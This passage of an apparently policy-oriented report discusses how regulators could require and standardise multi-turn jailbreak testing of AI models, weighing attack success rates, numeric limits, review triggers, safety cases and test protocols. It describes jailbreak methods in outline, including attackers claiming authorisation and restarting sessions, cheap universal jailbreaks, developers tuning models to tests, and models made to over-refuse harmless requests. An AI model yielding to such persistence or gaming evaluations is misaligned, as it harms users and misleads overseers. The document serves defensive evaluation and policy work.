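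A breakdown by class of attack can show that one technique accounts for most of a high average. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks in six classes. At the benchmark's middle levels, 10 of about 36,600 single-turn attacks led to a forbidden payment, compared with 130 of about 34,900 multi-turn attacks, a rate nearly 14 times as high. But one class produced 112 of those 130 successes, and without it the multi-turn rate was only about twice the single-turn rate. A developer that saw only the totals might try to defend its agent against long conversations in general, when most of the successful attacks used one technique.

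The drawback is that each class has a smaller sample. Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, or at most about 93 per class on average. If 11% of 93 attacks succeed, the margin of error is more than 6 percentage points. For most individual topics, such as prompt extraction, Cisco made only five attacks per model, so the success rate had to be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang therefore want developers to label results that are based on few attacks.

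A rate also means little without the method used to measure it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends reporting four things about a multi-turn test: the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the safeguards, whether each attempt starts afresh, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a harmful task. If a rule required these details, a shop could provide them in two sentences. It might report that 4 of 50 conversations with its chatbot, each new and at most ten messages long, ended in a refund its policy forbids. It would add that the testers saw only the chatbot's replies and that a promise of a refund did not count.

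A disclosure requirement would still let a developer release a model with a high attack success rate, so it would improve safety only if customers, journalists or regulators acted on the published figure.

### Numeric limits

The table applies two possible limits, and Cisco's proposed trigger for a review, to four of the models that Cisco tested.

| Model | Single-turn limit of 5% | Multi-turn limit of 10% | Review if the rates differ by over 15 points |
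|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pass (2.19%) | Fail (11.16%) | No review (8.97) |
| GPT-5.4 | Pass (2.74%) | Fail (24.68%) | Review (21.94) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fail (18.10%) | Fail (73.35%) | Review (55.25) |
| Nova 2 Lite | Fail (34.05%) | Pass (7.89%) | Review (26.16) |

GPT-5.4 passes the single-turn limit, although about a quarter of multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. A regulator that relied on this limit would miss that weakness. Nova 2 Lite is the only one of the 15 models that passes the multi-turn limit, but about a third of single prompts succeeded against it. Claude Opus 4.5 fails the multi-turn limit, although its single-turn attack success rate is only 2.19%. So a multi-turn limit can't replace a single-turn one, at least when the two tests use different attacks, as Cisco's probably did.

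If a regulator imposed both limits, none of the 15 models would pass. The rates can't show whether the models are not safe enough or the limits are too strict, because nothing connects a rate of 10% to a particular amount of harm. A fixed limit would need an absolute measure of safety, but Zhang and colleagues describe their multi-turn benchmark as a tool for controlled comparison and not "an absolute measure of model safety".

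Chance also matters near the limit. With about 466 attacks per model, the true multi-turn rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 10% for Nova 2 Lite, and from about 8% to 14% for Claude Opus 4.5, even if every attack was independent. A second test could easily put Claude Opus 4.5 under the limit. The success criterion can also change whether a model passes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on AI agents, scores the same 945 trials in three ways and gets 108, 152 or 141 successes, which are rates of 11.4%, 16.1% and 14.9%. The agents would pass a 15% limit under the first and third criteria but fail it under the second.

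FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could make the choice of limit less arbitrary. It requires a model to withstand widely available attacks that other developers already know how to stop. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* report, this minimum is much easier to define than a full argument for safety, which takes extensive risk modelling. A developer whose model fails has neglected known defences, regardless of the exact amount of harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make this minimum a condition of public contracts.

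The present version would not work as a multi-turn limit. Some of its attacks include a follow-up message, but the wording is fixed in advance, and FAR.AI has left for later versions any attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The standard is also a minimum based on current practice, so if every developer had the same weakness in long conversations, it would not require any of them to fix that weakness.

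### Triggers for review

The threshold matters less if a poor result leads only to a review, because a mistake then takes up some time but doesn't remove the right to sell the model. Conley and Chang propose two triggers for such reviews. As with their proposal on publication, they present these as practices that organisations "can consider adopting", not as law.

One proposal requires a manual review before deployment if a model's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule flags eight of the 15 models Cisco tested, including all three of Amazon's. Flagging Nova 2 Lite is useful even though its multi-turn rate is low, because a gap that large suggests either a weakness against single prompts or a fault in one of the tests.

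The rule does not flag Claude Opus 4.5, although about one in nine multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. The size of the gap does not measure danger. A model with a single-turn rate of 60% and a multi-turn rate of 70% would also escape review. A developer could avoid review by making its model worse. If GPT-5.4's single-turn rate rose from 2.74% to 10%, the gap would shrink to 14.68 points. A regulator would need a second trigger based on the rates themselves.

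Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), working with the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, found a related problem with a different gap in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They compared how often eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to plain requests and to single-turn jailbreaks. The average rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to understand the replies. The gap alone can't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to look at the conversations.

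Conley and Chang's other trigger is for changes between releases. The developer would retest the three attack techniques and the three types of content with the highest success rates, and hold the release for review if the rate for any of the six rose by more than 3 points. In Cisco's data, the three content types are hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. All six areas come from the single-turn test, so this rule would not detect a model that had become easier to manipulate over a conversation. It would also miss a rise in help with weapons, unless that rise showed up in one of the six areas.

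They chose 3 points because the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate was 2.11 points. That threshold works for the whole test of 2,006 prompts, but each of the six areas contains only some of them. Suppose an area has 200 prompts and a success rate of 28%. If the developer drew new prompts for each release, the measured rate would rise by more than 3 points about a quarter of the time even though the model had not changed. With six such areas and independent results, most releases would be delayed for no reason. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise but make it easier to train the model on them.

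A limit on regressions would also let a model that was very easy to jailbreak stay that way forever. A model that got 2.9 points worse at each of five releases would end up 14.5 points worse without triggering a review. Comparing each release with the best earlier one would catch this gradual decline, but not a poor starting point.

A law would have to specify what happens in the review. If the developer reviews its own model and may then release it whatever the outcome, the trigger does little more than delay the release. A stricter law could require a larger test with longer conversations, run by people outside the company, and a written decision that the regulator can challenge.

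### Arguing from all the evidence

A rule could instead require a safety case, the kind of documented argument that Google DeepMind's framework relied on. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute.

Their developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how many each member gets answered and how long that takes, instead of calculating an attack success rate. Red-teamers may send any input in any order, so they can hold conversations, start again or try single prompts. Such a rule would not need a separate multi-turn mandate, because the developer has to show that its testers are more skilled than a typical novice attacker and have at least the same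 resources, which would be impossible if they could send only one message.

The developer then estimates how much the extra time would discourage real attackers. Let *r* be the number of answers that an attacker needs, *Q* the number that they could use per day with an unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all of them. If *p* is the chance of causing the harm after a given amount of time, then:

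*p* with safeguards, after *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p* without safeguards, after *r* ÷ *Q* days

For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and can use two a day would need 30 days with an unprotected model. If jailbreaking adds 90 days, the attacker would need 120 days to have the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

Averaging over how long people are willing to try gives the extra risk from releasing the model:

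extra risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose there are 200 attempts a year, and the chance of success is 0.5% with no AI model, 2% with an unprotected one and 0.6% with a protected one. The unprotected model would cause three extra successes a year, and the protected one 0.2. The developer multiplies the number of extra successes by the damage per success and may release the model only if the result is below a threshold it set in advance.

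This method can account for safeguards that an attack success rate does not measure. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account. Clymer and colleagues also have the developer continue testing after release, because many more people then start looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so the one-month deadline left enough time to respond.

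However, the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well, such as how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that very cautious assumptions could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The method works badly for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, because the developer could not react in time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

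A safety case also gives the developer a lot of room to argue for the answer it wants. A regulator would need staff who could question the assumptions and rerun some of the tests. The two multi-turn numbers in a disclosure rule are cruder, but a customer can compare them quickly. A regulator can combine the designs by requiring published rates for every widely used model and a safety case only where a model could contribute to severe harm.

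### The case for a mandate

The simplest argument for requiring multi-turn tests is that real attackers don't stop after one message. Cisco's threat researchers studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including sessions with Claude Code and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers who got a refusal often persuaded the model by claiming they were authorised to do the work. Some opened new sessions halfway through a task. The logs show that persistence is an ordinary tactic, but they don't provide a success rate, and they come only from hackers careless enough to expose them.

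Buyers usually can't tell how a model holds up against such persistence. Conley and Chang point out that three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, use single prompts. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 is also single-turn. On single-turn tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe. In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang told Help Net Security that buyers and regulators should ask, "How does this model hold up against multi-turn, adaptive attacks?" A large company could run its own test, but a shop choosing a model for its refund bot probably could not.

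Developers also have little reason to publish bad results. A developer that reports a multi-turn attack success rate of 25% looks worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's rate is 70%. A mandate would remove this disadvantage by making both publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already release some multi-turn results, so the incentive to withhold them is not overwhelming. But each chooses its own test, and FAR.AI observes that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure.

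FAR.AI adds an argument that applies even if customers don't care. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable model that attackers can reach. Voluntary testing by careful developers doesn't make that model more secure. This is a good reason for a legal duty, though it supports a minimum standard more than it supports disclosure, since published rates would also show attackers which models to try.

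Several current proposals would make testing compulsory without specifying what kind. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026, which would require independent safety testing before AI systems are used or deployed. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed safety evidence before release and independent verification of developers' claims among the gaps in regulation.

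The British government disagrees with the committee. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to models developed overseas. The risk is real for a medium-sized market, but it depends on how strict the rule is. Most leading American developers have accepted the EU's code, which already requires them to test their safeguards. They would have little reason to leave Britain if it made them publish results from similar tests, but they might leave if it set a limit that no current model could meet.

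### Tuning to the test and refusing too much

Once a score has legal consequences, developers will try to improve the score, which does not always improve safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this Goodhart's law. It already happens to some extent with jailbreaks. FAR.AI rewrote published attacks before using them because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording that circulates online. Reusing that wording would have made the models look safer.

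Maple and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping their attacks secret. They also keep the judge's instructions secret, since a developer could train a model to get good scores from the judge. Multi-turn tests have some protection if the attacker writes each message in response to the model, because there is no fixed list of prompts to learn, as there is with scripted conversations. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the test for themselves. MLCommons lets authorised auditors and researchers inspect the evidence, and a regulator could do the same.

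Tuning a model for the official test can also make it safer. For example, a model trained to remember what a user asked five messages earlier may do better both on the test and against real attackers. Regulators can check for this by occasionally running kinds of attacks that the test does not include. A model that has really improved should do better on those too.

The easiest way to lower an attack success rate is to make the model refuse more requests. Maple and colleagues note that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. This matters a lot in cybersecurity, where honest researchers ask for much the same help as criminals. Nick Biasini of Cisco, who helped study the hackers' logs, told Axios that this puts the models "in a tough spot".

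A mandate should therefore require developers to report over-refusal, and to measure it in conversations as well. Suppose the shop cuts bad refunds from 8% to 1% by making its bot suspicious of anyone who asks what counts as a fault. A test with single harmless questions might miss the problem, but the bot would turn away a customer with a faulty coat who asks that question before requesting a refund. The shop should test honest conversations that resemble the attacks, and publish the share that end in a wrongful refusal next to the attack success rate. China's standard already tests both necessary and unnecessary refusals, although it uses single questions.

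### What publication gives away

A serious objection to Conley and Chang's proposal for rates by class of attack is that published weaknesses can help attackers choose a model and a method. MLCommons currently publishes an overall grade for each model but withholds each model's results by class of attack and by type of harm. It publishes results by class of attack only as averages over all eight models.

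Maple and colleagues give two reasons for not publishing more detail. First, they treat publication as irreversible and assess each decision by the worst realistic harm it could cause. Second, they think such sensitive results need a margin of error, which they can't yet provide because their judge is too unreliable. In a sample labelled by humans, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. They plan to publish more detail once the judge improves, but for weapons of mass harm they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all the models.

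More detail can also help defenders. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and the consortium now expects to publish them. So the right amount of detail depends on who could use it and for what.

Overall rates seem safe enough to publish. A determined attacker can find out that a model is weak by trying it, and FAR.AI estimates that using its software to find a universal cyberattack jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost about $24. An overall rate, such as 25% of multi-turn attacks succeeding, also doesn't show which attacks work. Rates by class of attack reveal more, so for severe harms a rule could restrict them to the regulator and approved researchers until the developer has had time to fix the problem. FAR.AI already does roughly this, publishing a redacted report and offering the full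 version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

### Models, products and open weights

Cisco's rates are for bare models, so a developer could fairly object that a limit on them would regulate something no customer uses. Chang told Help Net Security that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", and that the base model sets a floor for any product built on it. The point about guardrails is clearly right, but the claim about a floor is too strong, because a product can also be less secure than its model, for example when it gives the model access to email or payments.

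In its blog post about the study, Cisco concludes that no base model is safe against persistent attackers and that companies need protection outside the model. This conclusion serves Cisco's commercial interest, but it follows from the numbers. It suggests that a rule should cover both the model and the product. The model's developer would publish attack success rates for the bare model, which other companies need when they build on it, and for its own products with safeguards on. A company that changes the model's instructions or adds tools would test the result itself if the possible harm were serious enough.

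Open-weight models raise a harder problem because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Davies reports that they were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that an old, publicly known bypass still worked on the new model without changes. Because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, such a bypass works on them indefinitely.

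For the most severe harms, an attack success rate is therefore nearly irrelevant to an open-weight model. Testing a copy without safeguards to see what it would let people do would be more useful. The rate still matters for ordinary uses. A shop that builds its refund bot on an open-weight model doesn't want to remove the safeguards, and wants to know how well they hold up over ten messages. The parliamentary committee's list of gaps includes stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would make sense here because it is too late to fix a weakness found after release.

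### Different harms and changing tests

No single test suits every harm. In the MLCommons results, models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, the lowest rate of the 11 types of harm, and to 3.65% of those about indiscriminate weapons. Under single-turn jailbreaks, these rates rose to 16.67% and 17.85%, the two largest increases. A regulator that looked only at plain requests would have focused on other harms. For sexual content, the rate fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%.

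Multi-turn attacks will also matter more for some harms than for others. A fraudster can talk to a refund bot for as long as the shop allows, while somebody who wants a defamatory post may need only one answer. This is a good objection to requiring ten-turn conversations in every test, but a weaker one to a rule that lets testers do whatever a realistic attacker could do, including sending follow-up messages. Under that rule, the developer could use single prompts alone if it showed that longer conversations added nothing for the harm in question.

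Any detailed method will become outdated, and changes to a test can look like changes in the models. In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks reduced the share of safe answers by 19.8 points on average, compared with 7.57 points in the October 2026 version. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller drop is not evidence of safer models, because they had changed the models, the prompts, the attacks and the judge. If a law had set a limit of 10 points, the average result would have gone from failing to passing, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

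A legislature could avoid this by putting only the lasting parts in the statute: a duty to test with attackers who can continue the conversation and adapt, to report single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and to report over-refusal. A regulator could then set the number of turns and attempts, the kinds of attack, and any limit, and revise them every year or so. Testers have not agreed on a protocol, so the regulator would have to choose one. Maple and colleagues argue that the developers of a benchmark used for such purposes should explain why it includes each attack and harm, and state what it leaves out. Each time the test changed, the regulator would also need to run the new version on some older models to check whether a lower rate came merely from an easier test.

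## Agreeing on a standard test

A regulator can compare developers' attack success rates only if two laboratories testing the same model would get about the same rate. They need to use the same protocol, meaning the full set of procedures for running and scoring a test. *EvalSafetyGap*, which covers 373 studies, found no safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently across leading models. Agreeing on one requires many small decisions and one difficult trade-off. A fixed test becomes less realistic as attackers change their methods, but updating it makes results hard to compare over time.

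### What the protocol must fix

*EvalSafetyGap* lists six things that a jailbreak test must specify: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, the number of attempts and when to stop, how the judge scores replies, how the safeguards affect harmless requests, and exactly which system the test covers. Multi-turn tests also need a turn limit and a rule for starting over. The table restates these requirements as decisions for the refund bot's testers.

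| What to fix | One possible choice for the refund bot |
|---|---|
| Goals | 100 undeserved refunds, based on requests that customers have really made |
| Turn limit | Ten customer messages per conversation |
| Attempts | Three conversations per goal |
| Attacker | A named language model with fixed instructions, or people with stated experience and hours |
| What the attacker sees | The bot's replies, but not its instructions or any warnings from its filters |
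| Resets | The bot remembers nothing from earlier conversations, and neither does the attacker |
| Stopping rule | End a conversation at the first success, but hold all three conversations |
| Judge | A named model that reads the whole conversation and counts only refunds the bot issues |
| Target | The exact model version, date, instructions, temperature, filters and tools |
| Harmless requests | 100 honest conversations, scored for wrongful refusals |

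Some of these choices are easy to overlook, such as whether a reset clears the attacker's notes as well as the bot's memory. If the attacker keeps notes, the second conversation is a better-informed attack than the first, so the attempts are not independent. Another is whether the attacker can tell if the model refused or a filter blocked the reply, since that shows the attacker which safeguard to work on next.

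*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report the success rate at each, for example after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Testers who choose afterwards can pick the number that makes the model look best. Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to report these rates. For ten well-known models, the survey found published single-attempt rates for seven and 100-attempt rates for only two. A protocol also has to define how much the attempts must differ, since 100 near-copies of one message are not the same attack as 100 separate ideas.

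A product name is not enough to identify the system being tested, because the company can change the model, its instructions or its filters without changing the name, or send different requests to different models. Two laboratories that test the same product a month apart may therefore test different systems. Small differences in settings can also change results a lot. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an older study in which prompt formatting alone changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, by up to 76 points. That study tested ability, and nobody has shown that safety scores vary as much, but its result is a good reason to publish the exact prompt format.

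### Two reasonable protocols

Suppose two laboratories test the refund bot on the same 100 goals with the same attacking model. The first allows five messages per conversation, holds one conversation per goal and counts only issued refunds as successes. The second allows ten messages, holds three conversations per goal and also counts a firm promise of a refund. The table shows the first protocol changing into the second, one step at a time.

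| Protocol | Goals reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First laboratory | 8 |
| Ten messages instead of five | 14 |
| Also three conversations instead of one | 25 |
| Also counting promises (second laboratory) | 34 |

The first laboratory reports 8% and the second 34%, so under a limit of 10% the bot would pass only in the first. Neither laboratory has made a mistake. The first could argue that most customers give up after five messages and that a promise costs the shop nothing until it pays. The second could reply that fraudsters are more patient than most customers and that people expect a shop to keep its promises.

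The stopping rule can change the result again. If the second laboratory holds all three conversations for every goal and 60 of the 300 succeed, its rate per conversation is 20%. To save time, it could instead move on to the next goal after the first success. If 20 goals succeed in the first conversation, 8 more in the second and 6 more in the third, the laboratory holds only 252 conversations and records 34 successes, a rate of 13%. Stopping early removes the easiest goals from the later rounds, so the bot looks safer. The rate per goal is 34% either way, which is one reason to prefer that measure in a standard.

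### Scripts and adaptive attackers

Laboratories could avoid many of these disagreements by using scripted conversations, such as those in MultiBreak. Differences between their results would then come only from the model, the judge or chance.

But a script cannot react to the bot's replies. Suppose its third message is "So my loose thread counts as a fault?", and the bot has just asked for a photo. A real customer would send one or argue, but the script continues as if the bot had answered the question. If the attack then fails, the result may show only that the script didn't fit the conversation. NIST describes fixed test sets more generally as "only loose proxies for dynamic human interactive behavior", although they are easier to run at scale than red teaming.

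Public test scripts can also leak into the text that developers use to train their next models, even if nobody intends to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* describes how the company Scale AI checked for this problem in mathematics by writing new school-level questions in the style of a popular public test and giving both sets to many models. Some leading models did about equally well on both, but several Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new questions, so their old scores had probably overstated their ability. The same effect in a jailbreak test would make a model look safer than it is.

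It is hard to prove that a test has not leaked into training data. Some detection methods look for exact copies and miss paraphrases, while others need access to the training data, which developers rarely give. A test that has not leaked today may still end up in the data a developer collects next month.

An adaptive attacker avoids most of this, but its messages will differ from run to run. Even if the testers make the attacker's choices repeatable, the target may answer differently, and the conversations then diverge. With 100 goals and a success rate near 20%, two runs of the same test can easily differ by five percentage points.

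The attacker also improves, because laboratories usually use a recent language model for this job, and recent models are better at planning and persuasion than those of a year ago. Suppose the attack success rate against an unchanged model rises from 20% in 2026 to 35% in 2027. The model is easier to break with the tools of 2027, but it would be wrong to read the increase as a decline in its safeguards. Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had this problem, because the newer model faced a newer attacker.

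An attack success rate can also fall without the target model becoming any safer. In the ADVERSA test, the attacking model sometimes refused to write an attack. If a developer trains an attacking model to refuse more often, every target tested with it will look safer until the testers notice.

A document on automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, makes a useful distinction between how testers score replies and how they obtain them. The scoring should always be the same for every model. Testers should also give every model the same prompt if they want to find out how models respond to that prompt, but they learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that happens to suit it badly.

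The network wrote this about tests of ability, but it applies well to attacks. A regulator who wants to know how far a determined attacker would get should test every model against the same attacker, with the same information and number of tries, but let the attacker's messages differ.

### Keeping results comparable

Testers most often respond to leaks by keeping their tests secret. MLCommons keeps its jailbreak prompts private, and NIST now runs a general testing programme on data that developers have not seen, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Government testers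 have also built their own secret tests. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates leading models, used its own uncontaminated software-engineering benchmark to compare the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, and found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable.

When a laboratory tests a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer could keep a copy of every message. A secret test set is therefore fully secret only the first time it is used, unless the developer agrees not to store or study the messages. A regulator could make that a condition of the test. For adaptive attacks, the goals and the attacker's instructions need protecting.

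Another approach is for the laboratory to use one attacking model, with the same instructions and settings, for several years. It should choose a model that it can run on its own computers, because the company behind a model may withdraw it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, learned of this risk with judge models when it tested language models that recommend homes. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that losing the judge model breaks the whole evaluation, and asks for a written plan for replacing it.

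A frozen attacker becomes outdated, and developers can learn to defend against its usual tactics. It also creates a security problem, because a good reference attacker is a working jailbreak tool. A standards body could give it to approved laboratories but could hardly publish it, so other researchers would have to trust the results or apply for access.

Testers can learn more if they also keep an old model and test it next to the new one. For example, a laboratory could test a developer's 2026 and 2027 models with its attackers from both years.

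| | 2026 attacker | 2027 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 20% | 35% |
| 2027 model | 12% | 24% |

If the laboratory tested each model only in the year of its release, it would report that the attack success rate rose from 20% to 24%, and the safeguards would seem slightly worse. The full table shows that the new model resists both attackers better than the old one, but that attackers have improved faster than the safeguards, so a customer in 2027 faces a somewhat higher risk than one in 2026 did. A regulator needs both facts and can't learn either from a single rate.

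AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, uses a reference in this way. Its first version, from December 2024, compared each model's share of unsafe answers with that of a reference system based on openly available models. A model was rated "very good" if its share was less than half the reference's, and "poor" if it was more than three times the reference's. Only the top grade had an absolute requirement, fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000.

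Comparing against a reference model makes scores less sensitive to changes in the test, but the laboratory has to be able to preserve that model, which in practice often means choosing an open-weight one. After a few years, such a model may fail almost every test. If new attackers succeed against it 98% of the time, the laboratory learns little from comparing a modern model with it and needs a newer reference. Relative grades also depend on the choice of reference, so a model can be much safer than a weak reference and still be unsafe.

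Eventually every test needs new questions. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests combining a stable core of old questions with new secret ones, dating each release, and regularly checking the scores against human judgment. The old questions help a laboratory compare results from two years. Suppose attacks on an unchanged reference model succeed 10% of the time on the old questions in both years, and 16% of the time on the new ones. The new questions are then probably harder to defend against, and the laboratory can allow for this.

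The anchor has to be large for this to work, because with only 50 old goals, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The old goals are also the most likely to have leaked. A laboratory could replace a fifth of them each year, so that consecutive versions share most of the anchor but no goal stays in use for more than five years.

None of these measures works well with human red teams. A laboratory can't keep a human team the same, because people learn from every test and change jobs. It could have the same team attack an old and a new model in random order, which at least gives both models attackers of equal skill. For comparisons over several years, software is the better choice, with people looking for the weaknesses it misses.

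### Who is writing the standards

The AI Act calls for developers to use standardised protocols, but the bodies that might write one for multi-turn attacks have mostly started with easier subjects. The table lists the documents with the clearest scope.

| Document | Stage | Covers multi-turn attacks? | Prescribes a metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft, January 2026 | No, mainly tests of ability | No |
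| International network's best practice | Published, July 2026 | No, excludes safeguard tests | No |
| MLCommons AILuminate | In use since December 2024 | No, single prompts | Yes, a grade based on the share of unsafe answers |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Version 1.0, October 2026 | No, single-turn attacks | Yes, the share of unsafe answers with and without attacks |

NIST AI 800-2 gives advice on automated benchmarks, in which software runs the questions and scores the answers. NIST introduced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. In July, the international network was still citing the January draft.

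The NIST AI 800-2 draft focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also suit other properties such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses several practices that would help with jailbreak tests. The draft treats the number of trials per question as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, think repetition should be a basic requirement. They also want the final version to recommend reporting worst-case results and the severity of failures, not only averages.

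Their strongest example comes from a test of customer-service agents. When they had software check the full record of each conversation against a list of rules, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The final scores alone would not have revealed this. The draft already calls releasing full transcripts an emerging practice, and the researchers would make it a precondition for judging safety. Transcripts matter even more for multi-turn attacks, because a reader who has only the success rate can't tell whether the attacker was skilled. Transcripts of successful attacks on weapons safeguards would have to stay with the regulator.

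NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST to recommend red teaming and human review alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes areas such as housing and health care. In NFHA's own test, people who read the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

NIST has since released several related drafts, but none sets out a standard jailbreak test. In August 2026 it published a four-stage method to help organisations design their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This makes sense for a shop testing its refund bot, but it will produce more protocols. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) offers a draft vocabulary for attacks and defences that future standards can share. The draft focuses on AI agents and is open for comments until 18 December.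 A shared vocabulary is useful groundwork because laboratories can't agree on a protocol if they define terms such as "attack" differently.

The newest draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, which some NIST documents now use in place of "AI". The draft covers studies of how much a model helps people do something, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST has some experience of combining methods from a pilot in which evaluators used fixed tests, red teaming and trials with ordinary users on the same systems, then merged the results into one structured assessment (NIST, 2025).

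The international network published its document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It excludes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", including automated tests of whether a model refuses, and also excludes uplift studies and tests of agents. It says later publications may cover these areas.

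Some of its advice would still improve a multi-turn test. It tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and to record every change they make while refining a test, along with its reason and effect. Such a record would be valuable for attacks, because testers often adjust an attacking model until it works. A reader who knows that they tried 30 versions of the attacker on one model and 2 on another will treat the two success rates differently. The document also asks for tests that resemble real use, including the style of interaction, which for a chatbot is conversation.

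MLCommons has come closest to a standard test with a score. Its test already has secret prompts, a reference system and dated versions, but it lacks an attacker who continues the conversation. Adding one would probably make the judge's errors a bigger problem. China's standard also sets sample sizes and pass marks, but they apply to single questions that each provider writes for itself.

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were preparing a part on red teaming for ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI systems. NIST wants its work to fit in with such standards. Its 2025 outline for a general testing standard describes a broad framework for designing tests suited to particular systems. A red-teaming standard in the same style would have each laboratory choose and document a turn limit, which would make reports more complete, but laboratories could still choose different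 limits.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing robustness and cybersecurity standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Delays to these and other standards led the EU to postpone those rules. Article 15 gives the drafters little to work from, but they could settle the question for a recruitment bot by stating that an attacker may continue the conversation. The standards would not supply the protocols that Article 55 calls for with the most capable general-purpose models, because they are for high-risk systems.

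The government institutes in the international network could probably agree on a first multi-turn test faster than the formal standards bodies. Several of them already test leading models, and they could share a frozen attacker and a secret set of goals without publishing either. They would only need to agree on how to measure a success rate, not on what rate is acceptable. In the meantime, regulators could require anyone who publishes a rate to also report the choices listed in the refund-bot protocol. Two developers' rates would still not be directly comparable, but readers could see which differences might come from the test.

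## What multi-turn testing costs and who pays

A large automated multi-turn test costs a few thousand dollars in computing at late-2026 prices. The people who design the test, check the judge and look for new attacks cost far more. Their work also takes weeks, and some developers now release a new model every two or three weeks. The largest developers can easily afford this, but small developers, companies that build on someone else's model, and regulators may not be able to.

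### A budget for an automated test

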